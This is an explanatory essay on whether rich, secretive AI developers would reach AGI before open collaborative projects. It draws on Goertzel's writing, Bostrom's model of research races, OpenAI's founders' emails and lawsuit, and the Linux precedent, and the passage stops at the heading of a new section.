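# Would well-funded actors working alone reach artificial general intelligence before open collaborative projects?

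## What the argument claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) describe two ways to build it. A select group of brilliant and morally upright people could build it in a top-secret installation, or programmers anywhere could build it in the open, the way they build Linux, a free operating system whose code anyone may read and improve.

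Open AGI projects have had to answer the objection that a rich, determined group working in private would reach AGI first. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who worked on the open-source AGI project OpenCog, leaned towards the open approach, but their paper dealt mainly with safety. They admitted that their reasons were intuitive and that the other side had intuitive reasons too. The Singularity Institute for AI, a research body that had helped to found OpenCog, had already come to prefer closed development.

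### The race argument

Goertzel ran into the objection after he and several colleagues circulated a petition for transparent AI. Goertzel (2016), in *Transparent AGI*, reported that many commenters expected big companies to dominate the field, buying any small group that made an important discovery. Readers then argued the matter out beneath his post. Put in order, the reasoning is this:

1. Building AGI takes large resources: money, computers and a big staff.
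2. A determined actor, such as a large company or a government, can gather those resources.
3. That actor can use whatever open projects publish, and need not publish anything in return.
4. Therefore that actor reaches AGI before any open project does.

A reader called Giulio argued that resources are decisive because working AI needs an army of scientists, engineers, programmers and managers, which the technology giants can afford. He allowed that a couple of mad scientists in a garage might have the crucial idea. But he thought they would publish it, because they would be idealists who dislike secret projects, and Google, Facebook or IBM could then copy the research without even having to buy the inventors. Another reader cited the board game Go as a precedent. Two years earlier, Clark and Storkey had published a paper on playing Go with convolutional networks, a type of neural network,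 and this reader had thought it was clearly the missing piece for a professional-strength program. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had the expertise, money and hardware ready, and it took the last step with AlphaGo.

If an open team and a closed team have equal budgets and equally able people, the premise about copying implies that the closed team can never be behind on knowledge alone. The open team knows whatever the world has published, and the closed team knows all of that plus its own unpublished findings.

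Even so, the conclusion does not follow from the three premises alone. It also requires that open projects cannot raise comparable resources, and that the closed team loses no more from secrecy, in outside help and criticism, than it gains from its private knowledge. Goertzel denied that open projects must stay poor. He replied that OpenCog could find backers if it showed a real breakthrough, and that some national governments are richer than Google. An anonymous reader doubted this, asking why a government would pay for work that a rival government could copy for free.

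### Two opposite conclusions about release

People who accept the race argument still disagree about whether anyone should publish AI models and research. Some conclude that because open projects cannot win, publishing only helps the winner and reckless actors. Others conclude that closed actors will build artificial general intelligence anyway, so publishing does little harm and lets more people benefit.

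Opponents and supporters of release start from the same factual claim about who reaches artificial general intelligence first, so that claim cannot settle whether release is good. That is an evaluative question, and each side needs further premises to answer it. Opponents must add that open work gives the leader, or some reckless party, something it would otherwise lack, and that the resulting harm outweighs the benefit to everyone else. Supporters must add that dangerous users gain little and that the benefit reaches people who would otherwise go without.

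The pessimistic conclusion is also in tension with its own premise. The further ahead a closed actor is, the less it can learn from open work, so release does little to help a runaway winner. This doesn't answer the worry about reckless actors. Supporters of release have a similar problem, because models far behind the leader may pose little danger but also bring less benefit.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who campaigned with Goertzel for transparency, firmly believed that well-funded actors would get there first, but he still favoured openness. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he expected the first human-level AI to need computing resources that only a few institutions have. He also expected their lead to grow, as intelligence earned money and money bought more intelligence. He wanted transparency because a few large AIs would then shape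 the world, and he trusted no organisation to build them in secret. He conceded that open source might help a "Dr. Evil", but relied on governments to find and stop such a person's system, which would be hard to hide at the necessary scale. Governments might not manage this, but his position is coherent, and it shows that someone can expect the rich to win without favouring secrecy. Similarly, someone who thought an open project could reach AGI first might oppose it for that very reason. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) makes a related distinction between whether openness speeds up AI and whether faster AI is desirable.

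Both attitudes to release are easy to find today, though the people who hold them seldom spell out a race argument. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, broadly supports open models but has warned that people could misuse them for cyber or biological attacks, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued in August 2026 that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, as Fortune (2026) reported. Chinese state media outlet Xinhua makes a similar case against American firms in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), which describes closed development as an oligopoly that monopolises both the benefits and the risks. The AI company Thinking Machines accepts something from each side. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* calls safe open models public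 goods, but adds that the risk of misuse is real and that release is irreversible. A developer that withholds a model can still release it later.

### Weights, training and benchmarks

Release is irreversible because of what a model consists of. Most of the systems at issue today are language models, programs that compute how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. Their behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers called weights (or parameters). To set them, a training program runs the model on a passage of text, compares the model's probabilities with the word that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers call this stage pretraining, and they usually follow it with shorter training on conversations and tasks.

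Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of weights in use for each token, and D the number of tokens. Take Marin 535B-A23B, a model that an open project called Marin began to train in August 2026. It has 535 billion weights but sends each token through only 23 billion of them, a design known as a mixture of experts. The plan was to train on 18.75 trillion tokens, according to the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). The rule then gives about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 2.7 × 10^24 that Huxiu reported. A machine doing a billion operations a second would need some 86 million years to get through them. Marin planned on about three months, using eleven of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72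 systems, each a cabinet of 72 linked processors.

A model's weights are expensive to make but not to copy. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI let anyone download the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026) reported that they take up about 1.56 terabytes and need a server with roughly eight specialised Nvidia processors to run. A modest company could afford that, but most households could not. Once weights are released, people can copy them indefinitely and fine-tune them, meaning train them a little further on new data. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that fine-tuning can strip out the developer's safeguards at little cost.

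Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes as standardised tests that rank models. In September 2026, the institute reported research finding that benchmarks often fail to measure what they are meant to measure. A benchmark score is therefore sometimes weak evidence of general ability.

### What it means to be first

No benchmark shows when AI becomes AGI. Definitions differ on how wide a range of work an AGI must handle, and on whether it must match an ordinary adult or the best expert in each field. Goertzel and Pitt saw a clear conceptual difference between AGI and narrow AI, which handles only particular kinds of task, but thought it would be hard to test for the difference rigorously. Shortly before they wrote, about a dozen AGI experts had held a workshop largely to devise such tests. The experts reached no definitive conclusions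 and recommended making an overall judgement from several different scenarios.

In *Transparent AGI*, Goertzel thought it more likely that AGI would emerge from many components over years of incremental work than from a single trick. In that case, there would be no obvious point at which someone had got there first, and he expected the design to leak along the way, because companies lose staff and are bad at keeping secrets for long. If a fairly simple design instead gave whoever knew it dramatically better performance than anything before, there would be a moment of discovery, a winner, and a reasonable argument for keeping the design secret, provided one trusted the winner.

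When ability rises gradually, it can be hard to say who is ahead. Moonshot's figures, reported by CafeF, put its downloadable model Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 16 of 37 tests, but behind on most. It can also be hard to date an achievement. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as an online service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, but the company must have had the model working before either date. A claim that someone reached AGI first could refer to the end of training, first use inside the company, first sale, or the day outsiders could run the system themselves.

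Goertzel and Pitt supplied another candidate, the "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that makes human-level AGI look broadly achievable to the public and policy makers. A secret project might cross the technical threshold well before it had such a moment, and an open project might have one with a system that fell short of the threshold. The race argument is therefore best read as claiming that closed actors reach each level of ability earlier than open ones. How much this matters depends on how long they keep the lead. Estimates collected in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* put it at three to nine months.

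### What "open" can mean

The word "open" covers several arrangements, and much confusion in this debate comes from switching between them. It helps to start with closed models, which Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) define in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* as systems that take in a user's text, process it by a hidden procedure and return text. Anthropic's Claude works this way. The user never has a copy of the model, and the developer can change or withdraw it.

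An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example, and like most such models it comes from a company that can keep its training data and much of its method private. A fully open model comes with its data, code and method as well, so an outsider with enough computers can also rebuild it and find out why it turned out as it did. The research institute Ai2 published the entire dataset of 5.9 trillion tokens on which it trained its Olmo 3 models (Ai2, 2025). James Landay, who directs Stanford HAI, thinks "open" is too generous a word for weights alone. "That's open distribution," he said in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). Some models fall between the two categories. Nvidia, for example, publishes much but not all of the training data for its Nemotron models, according to Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026).

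Those terms describe a finished model, whereas open release is the act of publishing a model or result for anyone to use. It can follow work done entirely in private. In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop. Outsiders could then use and build on them, but the release did not mean the public had helped develop them.

An open collaborative project does its work in public, with contributors from many organisations or none. Marin is the clearest current example among large language models. It calls itself an open lab, shares its code, data, experiments and mistakes in real time, and invites anyone to try out a new architecture or dataset. The team documents its entire 535-billion-parameter training run on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code (Hall, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, 2026). It also published a forecast of the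 model's score before training was complete, so that anyone could check it afterwards (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026).

Marin is not a purely open collaboration. It has ten full-time staff at a single organisation, Open Athena, and the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife donated the computing power for the run. Still, it differs in kind from Meta's release. If Meta reached AGI in private and then published the weights, the public would have AGI through open release, but open collaboration would not have reached it first.

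### Money and openness are separate properties

The race argument sets a rich, closed actor against a poor, open one. Money and openness can combine in other ways:

| | Closed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| **Well funded** | Anthropic and OpenAI, for their leading models | Meta, with Muse Glimmer; Reflection AI, with an open model planned |
| **Little money** | No clear example | Arcee AI, with open weights; Marin, with open collaboration |

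Mint reported that Reflection AI, an American startup, had raised more than $2 billion before it released any model. Arcee AI, another American startup, risked much of its remaining cash in late 2025 on a 33-day pretraining run and published the resulting weights. Giulio's reasoning roughly predicts that the cell for poor, secretive groups would be empty, because inventors without money cannot pay the many support staff they need, and the idealists among them would rather publish. But outsiders would be unlikely to know if such a group were making progress.

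An actor can move from one cell to another, as OpenAI has. When it launched, its founders planned to spend a billion dollars over ten years or more, as Goertzel's post *OpenAI — quick thoughts* noted, and openness was part of the brand. It now sells access to its leading models and keeps their weights private, although it published the weights of one family, gpt-oss, in August 2025. So "open" often describes a particular release more accurately than a company.

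The table helps in interpreting evidence about the race. If expensive models keep beating cheap ones, that supports the premise about resources, but it does not show that secrecy helps, because a rich actor may choose to publish. Moonshot had a commercial reason to publish. It stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled the earlier Kimi K3 because it lacked computing capacity, and Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that publishing the weights could spread the model well beyond Moonshot's own machines.

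It is less certain that a company would still publish its work once it took the lead. The essay *Open Weight Durability* (2026) attributes today's open-weight releases to temporary conditions, including overinvestment in AI and the lead OpenAI and Anthropic hold over everyone else. Its author doubts that a Chinese laboratory would keep releasing weights once its models beat Claude or GPT. If that is right, openness is mostly a strategy for well-funded actors that are behind, and the first actor to reach AGI will probably be closed when it does, even if it published earlier work.

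## The case that well-funded actors arrive first

In a comment on Goertzel's 2016 post, Giulio argued that only rich firms can pay the large staff needed to build working AI, and that these firms can copy any breakthrough an idealist publishes. He still signed the petition for transparent AI. Goertzel replied that an open project with a breakthrough to show could raise its own money.

A later commenter on *Transparent AGI* saw a timing problem in that answer. People usually recognise a big breakthrough only in hindsight or after a spectacular demonstration such as AlphaGo's, which itself takes money and staff. If so, open inventors need funding before they can show that they deserve it, and the few experts who see the idea's value early will take it to their own employers. Another reader objected that a firm that needs an idea will also want the person who had it, because nobody else understands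 its context as well. That would benefit the inventor, but the firm would still get the idea.

None of these readers offered any figures, but a simple model in a footnote to Bostrom's 2016 report can supply some. Bostrom used it to ask whether openness favours large research groups or small ones.

### Why secrecy favours large groups

Suppose that building AGI takes k key ideas, and that each researcher finds any given idea at a constant rate of r per year. The probability that one researcher still lacks the idea after y years is then e^(−ry). If n researchers tell one another everything, they search n times as fast, so the probability that all of them still lack it is e^(−rny), and the probability that they have found it is 1 − e^(−rny). If the ideas turn up independently of each other, the group needs k such successes, and its chance of having all of them within y years is

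P = (1 − e^(−rny))^k

The exponent k makes size especially valuable. Suppose r = 0.01, so that a lone researcher would take a century on average to find any particular idea, and suppose AGI requires five ideas (k = 5) to be found within two years. A group of 10 has an 18% chance of finding each idea, but only about a 0.02% chance of finding all five. A group of 100 has an 86% chance of finding each idea and a 48% chance of finding all five, which is about 2,500 times the smaller group's chance.

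If four of the five ideas are already public, each group has to find only the last one. The chances then become 0.18 and 0.86, and the ratio falls to about 4.8. Bostrom concluded that perfectly closed development would strongly favour large groups, but that a group's chance would be roughly proportional to its size if the winner only had to add one final insight to ideas that were already public.

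The large group is still well ahead in the second case, even though publication helps small groups catch up, so this is less of a problem for the race argument than it first seems. The example also takes the four public ideas as given, and doesn't specify who published them or whether the large group had to publish anything itself.

### Copying that runs one way

Suppose a public pool of 300 researchers publishes everything, while a firm of 100 publishes nothing. The firm can either ignore the pool's work or read it. If it reads the work, it learns each idea from whoever finds it first, so it progresses as fast as a group of 400. A group of n researchers takes an average of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / (rn) years to find all five ideas, where r is the yearly rate at which each researcher finds a given idea.

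| | Chance within six months | Chance within two years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm of 100, ignoring the pool | 0.01 | 0.48 | 27 months |
| Public pool of 300 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 9 months |
| Firm of 100, reading the pool | 0.48 | 0.998 | 7 months |

A firm that ignores outside research usually loses to the pool, but the premise about copying implies that a firm that reads it can never finish after the pool. With these numbers, the firm that reads finishes first in almost exactly half of cases. In the other half, the pool finds its own last missing idea before the firm does, and the two finish together.

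If the firm published everything instead, there would be a single pool of 400 people, and everyone would finish in about seven months. In this model, secrecy therefore slows everyone else by a little over two months on average without making the firm any faster. Even a secretive group of ten that read the pool's work would never finish behind the pool, though it would finish ahead only about 7% of the time. A larger staff makes the firm more likely to have a result worth keeping secret.

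Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who by then led AI work at Tesla, applied much the same reasoning to OpenAI in a January 2018 email. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, and came out through the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, two of OpenAI's founders. Karpathy wrote that other laboratories could re-implement almost any published algorithmic advance straight away, and that such advances were inert without scale. He thought that OpenAI could not compete with Google on money, and that if it kept publishing, it might be making things worse by helping Google for free.

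Karpathy also thought that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s, and that computing power might even be sufficient for AGI. This is in some tension with the copying argument, because if ideas matter that little, giving them away does little harm. The copying argument fits best with the argument from resources if ideas and scale multiply each other's effects, so that the same trick yields more on a bigger machine and publishing it helps the owner of the biggest machine most. Karpathy probably meant this when he called algorithms inert without scale.

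The emails contain one clear instance of copying. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to train simulated bodies to run an obstacle course. He knew this because DeepMind acknowledged it in its technical papers. A much richer rival did build on OpenAI's published work, but OpenAI could also learn from the results DeepMind published. A rich actor can learn from open projects without them learning from it only if it stops publishing its own work.

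### What the model omits

Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic. Its largest omission is compute. In the formula, a group that has all k ideas has succeeded, even if it cannot afford a machine to run them on. Bostrom expected that if everyone had the same algorithms, the remaining differences between developers would come mainly from computing power and data. Because wealth easily buys computing power, he thought openness would then tie influence over advanced AI more closely to existing wealth and power. But if hardware were plentiful and the world lacked only a final algorithm, openness would improve a small group's odds. Whether adding compute to the model strengthens or weakens the race argument therefore depends on whether hardware or ideas are the bottleneck.

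The formula also assumes that 300 strangers share every finding at once and never duplicate work. If half of the pool's effort went on duplicated or misunderstood work, the pool would perform like 150 people and take 18 months on average. The firm that reads the pool's work would take 11, so its average lead would grow from about two months to seven. But large firms also lose effort to duplication and misunderstanding, and a secretive firm may spend months on a hopeless problem that an outsider would have warned it about.

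Copying takes time, which helps the open side. Bostrom pointed out that implementing someone else's idea takes effort, so its originator may have an effective monopoly for a while even after publishing it. In the example, half of the races ended in a tie. If the firm needed even a short time to absorb what it read, the pool would win those races, and the firm would finish first at most half of the time instead of never losing. This assumes that the pool's members absorb one another's work faster than the firm does, which they may not. Bostrom also noted that companies do original research partly to keep up with the state of the art. So a firm that hopes to copy quickly must already employ people who work close to the frontier, as Google did in 2016 and a rich newcomer with no researchers would not.

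### OpenAI's move from open to closed

OpenAI is the most useful real case because its founders set up an open laboratory and then came to accept much of the race argument. Their emails record how their reasoning changed, but the emails became public through a lawsuit, and each side had an interest in which ones people read.

From the beginning, Altman cared about who would develop AI first. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. In June he wrote that there would be a continuing conversation about what to open-source, and by November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

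The public launch that December sounded more open. OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, would share any patents with the world, and would collaborate freely with other institutions. It also said its funders had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. Musk had insisted on announcing far more than $100 million, so that the project would not sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook, and had promised to cover whatever the other donors did not. OpenAI later reported receiving only $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk, plus free and discounted computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

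Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent warned Musk that open-sourcing AI could make the world less safe. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should share less as it came nearer to its goal, and Musk answered "Yup". Sutskever was considering a hard takeoff, in which an AI's abilities rise very suddenly. If safe AI were also harder to build than unsafe AI, he argued, publishing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

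Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment. Bostrom argued in the same year that openness attracts able young researchers because they want to publish and build a reputation. A laboratory that cannot match Google's salaries can offer them the chance to publish instead.

Part of this plan was public. When OpenAI had 60 full-time researchers and engineers, it promised on an early mission page not to keep information "private for private benefit", but said it expected to create formal processes for withholding technologies that raised safety concerns.

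Their views on money changed later and for a different reason. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that the field could not build AI because it lacked key ideas. He said that powerful ideas came from top people, and that massive computer clusters helped but mattered less. By June 2017 he thought that 95% of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. He explained that researchers previously could not spread one experiment over many machines. Google's big cluster let it run more experiments than a university laboratory, but not larger ones, so a university could still compete. New methods now let researchers use hundreds of chips for a single experiment a hundred times the size, so the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times.

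OpenAI's work on Dota 2, a video game in which teams fight each other, seems to have persuaded Sutskever. The program kept improving as the researchers added computing power. In July 2017 he asked for an increase from 600 to 5,000 GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks. He estimated that one of Google's laboratories had about 100,000. He also thought that developers could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. Sutskever had started from the opposite view and changed his mind after seeing results, which is good evidence for the race argument's first premise. But he had an interest in making this case, because he was asking a donor for a bigger budget.

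Musk raised the risk of theft in the same month, when he forwarded an article about China's plans for AI. He commented that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed, and that this was perhaps another reason to change course. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, agreed completely and outlined a path from a non-profit to a for-profit company and eventually to a government project.

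Negotiations over the for-profit company broke down in September 2017, when Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that his terms could give him absolute control over AGI. By the following January Musk thought OpenAI was certain to fail against Google, and he forwarded Karpathy's email, commenting that it was exactly right. He left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

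OpenAI's leaders came to agree with him about the amount. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, and explained that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power and that it would need to invest billions of dollars. In the draft that Altman had sent to Musk, OpenAI had been franker, admitting that it had not managed to raise that much as a non-profit. Investors in the new company could make a profit, but the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything beyond that went to the non-profit, which kept control. Microsoft said in July that it would invest $1 billion. That October, Altman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised.

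OpenAI then published less, as its founders had foreseen. In an April 2018 draft of its charter, OpenAI stated that it published most of its research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. Five years later it kept the details of its latest model, GPT-4, secret. Musk sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). According to The Decoder, he also claimed that the secrecy around GPT-4 served commercial ends and not safety. OpenAI replied by publishing emails, including the one in which Musk had said "Yup".

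On 18 May 2026, a jury of nine in Oakland, California, found after about two hours that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original non-profit structure, Goldman reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explained that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict. Musk said he would appeal. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gave the cut-off dates for his three claims as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, and the jurors placed any harm to him before those dates. The verdict therefore suggests that the change Musk complained of was well under way before GPT-4, though it doesn't show that OpenAI stayed true to its founding aims.

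The sums involved are now larger than any in the emails. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must also pursue a stated mission, in October 2025. In March 2026 it closed a $122 billion funding round, as Tom's Hardware reported. That is more than twelve times what Sutskever once thought the hardware for AGI would cost.

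### What determination adds to money

The race argument is about actors who are determined as well as rich, and some of the advantage attributed to money may come from determination. In Bostrom's formula, n should count only the people who are looking for the ideas that AGI needs. A company may employ 1,000 AI researchers but have only 50 looking for those ideas, while the rest improve advertising or search. With the same five ideas and two years, those 50 have a chance of about 0.10. A laboratory with 100 researchers, all working on AGI, has a chance of 0.48.

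In *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the poster feared that a $15 million investment in a startup called Vicarious would set off $450 million of similar projects over ten years. The poster estimated that this would pay for about 1,500 person-years of basic AGI research. One commenter thought 1,500 looked small next to the roughly 150,000 person-years already spent on AI. Another replied that most AI research overlapped little with AGI theory. How threatening a newly funded project looks depends largely on which commenter was right.

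OpenAI was determined before it had large sums of money, so its early years give some idea of what determination can do without them. It was able to recruit researchers, some of whom gave up a lot of money to join. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make massive counter-offers to the whole team. He proposed raising everyone's pay, and Sutskever promised to stay. OpenAI soon paid its founding researchers $275,000 a year plus stock, although one of them had reportedly had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook.

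Determination could also produce results. In August 2017, with about 55 staff, OpenAI's program beat the best human players at the one-against-one version of Dota 2. A few months later Brockman, who was not a neutral judge, argued that the field had seen only two major demonstrations of working systems in five years, this one and DeepMind's AlphaZero. Determination also led to overoptimistic forecasts. In July 2017 Sutskever expected OpenAI to have completely solved adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a neural network, by the end of August. He also expected the field to have completely solved robotics within three years, but neither happened on schedule.

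Founders' resolve sometimes made it harder to raise money. Brockman and Sutskever very much wanted Musk's backing but refused his terms. According to OpenAI (2024), he then proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla with an immediate billion-dollar budget, but the team did not want to work there. Founders who cared less about AGI, or about who controlled it, would probably have accepted. OpenAI's leaders instead spent the following months looking for capital elsewhere. They considered selling digital tokens to the public, dropped the idea after Musk and some of their own safety staff objected, and settled on a capped-profit structure.

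The results that made OpenAI famous, ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, came after it received its large funding in 2019. Altman and Brockman were in charge before and after the funding, so their resolve alone cannot account for the difference. Money cannot account for all of it either, because the staff also grew, the methods improved, and the company had several more years to work.

Musk gave OpenAI a 0% chance of being relevant beside Google "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". His pessimism looks foolish in retrospect, but people might not remember that condition. OpenAI's resources then changed dramatically, so his forecast was never tested.

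The comparison with Google weakens the race argument. In January 2018 Google had far more money and computing power than OpenAI, and it had submitted 83 papers to a leading machine-learning conference, compared with 20 to 30 from each of the top American universities. Yet OpenAI, a smaller laboratory, launched ChatGPT before Google launched anything like it, though only with billions of dollars behind it. This favours a modest version of the argument, in which an actor needs a great deal of money but the richest does not always win. Among those with enough money, determination may well decide the order, but nobody has a good way to measure it in advance, and people can easily attribute it to the winner afterwards.

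### Did OpenAI have to close?

OpenAI's history shows that its leaders had motives for moving away from openness, but not that they had no choice, so people who use the company as proof that openness loses need more evidence.

The objection is weaker against the claim that OpenAI needed investors. Its founders tried donations first. In September 2017 Altman saw a definite path to tens of millions of dollars in gifts, while Brockman and Sutskever believed that hundreds of millions were possible. By January, Brockman was reporting some interest in donating and very strong interest in investing. Gifts came to $137 million over several years, far short of the billions a year that Musk himself came to think necessary. The shortfall was partly an accident of personalities, since Musk had stopped paying during a quarrel over control. OpenAI (2025) complained in its court filing that he never came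 close to giving the $1 billion he had pledged. But even the full $1 billion would have covered only a few months of that spending.

The evidence that OpenAI needed secrecy is much weaker than the evidence that it needed investors. Sutskever argued for becoming less open in January 2016, when he still thought that ideas mattered more than clusters, and his argument was about safety, with no mention of money. Musk was worried about China in 2017. Karpathy was worried about Google and recommended an alliance with Tesla. The draft announcement of the new company cited the cost of computing as the reason for its structure, and did not tell investors that OpenAI would have to stop publishing. None of the founders seems to have tried and failed to raise billions for an open laboratory.

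A later email makes the commercial motive plain. In October 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model that people could run on their own computers and that was about as capable as GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. He wanted to do this before a rival such as Stability did. He expected the release to discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and to make it harder for new efforts to get funding (the passage came out in the lawsuit and is reproduced in Willison, 2026). His willingness to give a model away when that would hurt competitors is hard to reconcile with the claim that circumstances forced OpenAI into secrecy.

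Someone who accepts the race argument can reply that the pressure is real even if nobody wrote it down. Investors pay for a share in something scarce, and a laboratory that gives its best work away has less to sell. A laboratory that is behind also has Karpathy's reason to stop publishing, since its richer rivals can make more use of its discoveries than it can. This argument about incentives is plausible but has exceptions. Reflection AI raised more than $2 billion while planning an open model, and Meta and several Chinese firms have released the weights of expensive models. Secrecy also had a drawback for OpenAI. By Sutskever's account, openness was how it recruited, and it could give that up only when it had other things to offer.

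OpenAI is an imperfect test of open collaborative projects because it was never one. It published much of its work and welcomed partners, but its employees did that work in-house, under a board that could block a release. A project with hundreds of outside contributors would have been harder to close off, since any of them could have continued from the code already published. It would probably also have been harder to raise $1 billion from Microsoft for such a project.

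The founders' experience still supports the race argument in a way the model cannot, because the model assumes that the open pool stays open until the end. In practice, a promising open laboratory that discovers it needs billions has to raise the money from those who have it, and it may change its rules in the process. An open group could then make the early discoveries but be a closed company by the time it reached AGI.

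## The case that open collaboration can arrive first

In *Transparent AGI*, Ben Goertzel answered the race argument by pointing to founders whom a rich company cannot buy. Some already have money from other work, like those behind OpenAI, and others are too "crazy / idealistic" to sell, like his own colleagues at OpenCog. He thought that if such people made enough progress to start an open movement, and the movement then grew fast enough, it might beat the big technology companies.

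OpenAI has since become an awkward example, because its founders refused to join Tesla but took billions from investors and stopped publishing their best work. A founder who can't be bought may still need more money than donors will give. Goertzel made a similar point in spring 2026, writing in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that trusting the founders, himself included, never works reliably once they are under enough pressure from capital.

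His remedy is a new organisation, OpenBGI, in which a foundation holds the open-source code and a mission that nobody can revoke, while a company earns money. OpenAI also put a non-profit in charge of a company, but Goertzel thinks the non-profit was bound to lose because it had no money and no way to enforce its authority. He wants both halves of OpenBGI to have funds and staff. When he wrote, he was still looking for investors and senior managers, so the structure has not yet faced the pressure that changed OpenAI.

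### What Linux needed

Goertzel cited Linux as a precedent for an open movement beating rich companies, calling it an "inexact but meaningful" analogue. He thought AGI was more like an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the hardware, than a user interface. Companies have usually been better at polishing interfaces, while open-source programmers have been good at deep technical work.

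Linux had several advantages that an AGI project may lack. Linus Torvalds began writing the kernel in 1991 on his own PC, using free tools, and anyone with a PC could join. The work was also easy to divide. A volunteer could write the code for a single device, test it at home and send it in, and most mistakes would affect only people who owned that device. Companies also had a reason to fund Linux, since they all need a good operating system but few need to own one. IBM announced that it would spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001, and today paid employees of technology companies write most of the kernel. Linux is therefore a better example of an open project that rich companies found useful than of unpaid idealists beating the rich.

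Linux also wasn't first. Torvalds was imitating Unix, which Bell Labs had begun developing in 1969, so he knew from the start roughly what the finished system should do. Linux shows that an open project can overtake closed ones when it has their work to imitate, but it gives much less support to the claim that an open project could reach AGI first.

Some of the work on a large language model can be divided among contributors, as the work on Linux was. People can clean data, write training code, design tests and run small experiments separately, and Marin invites outsiders to do this. The main training run is harder to divide because each adjustment to the weights starts from the result of the previous one. The processors have to exchange information constantly, and nobody can test a change to the full model at home. Marin planned its largest run on 792 Nvidia Blackwell processors. OpenAI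 trained GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, on 100,000 of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*.

Volunteers might supply the processors too. Goertzel and Pitt reported interest in running OpenCog on volunteers' machines, much as SETI@home used idle home computers to search for radio signals from other civilisations. Developers have since trained language models over ordinary internet connections. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) describes a June 2026 run in which the company Pluralis trained a model with 8 billion weights on thousands of processors of different types, some of them in gaming PCs. Earlier that year, another network of independently owned computers trained one with 72 billion. These runs show that models can be trained outside a data centre, but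 not that volunteers can match a company's total computing power, which would depend on how many machines they can gather and how much time those machines lose waiting for one another.

### The "no moat" memo

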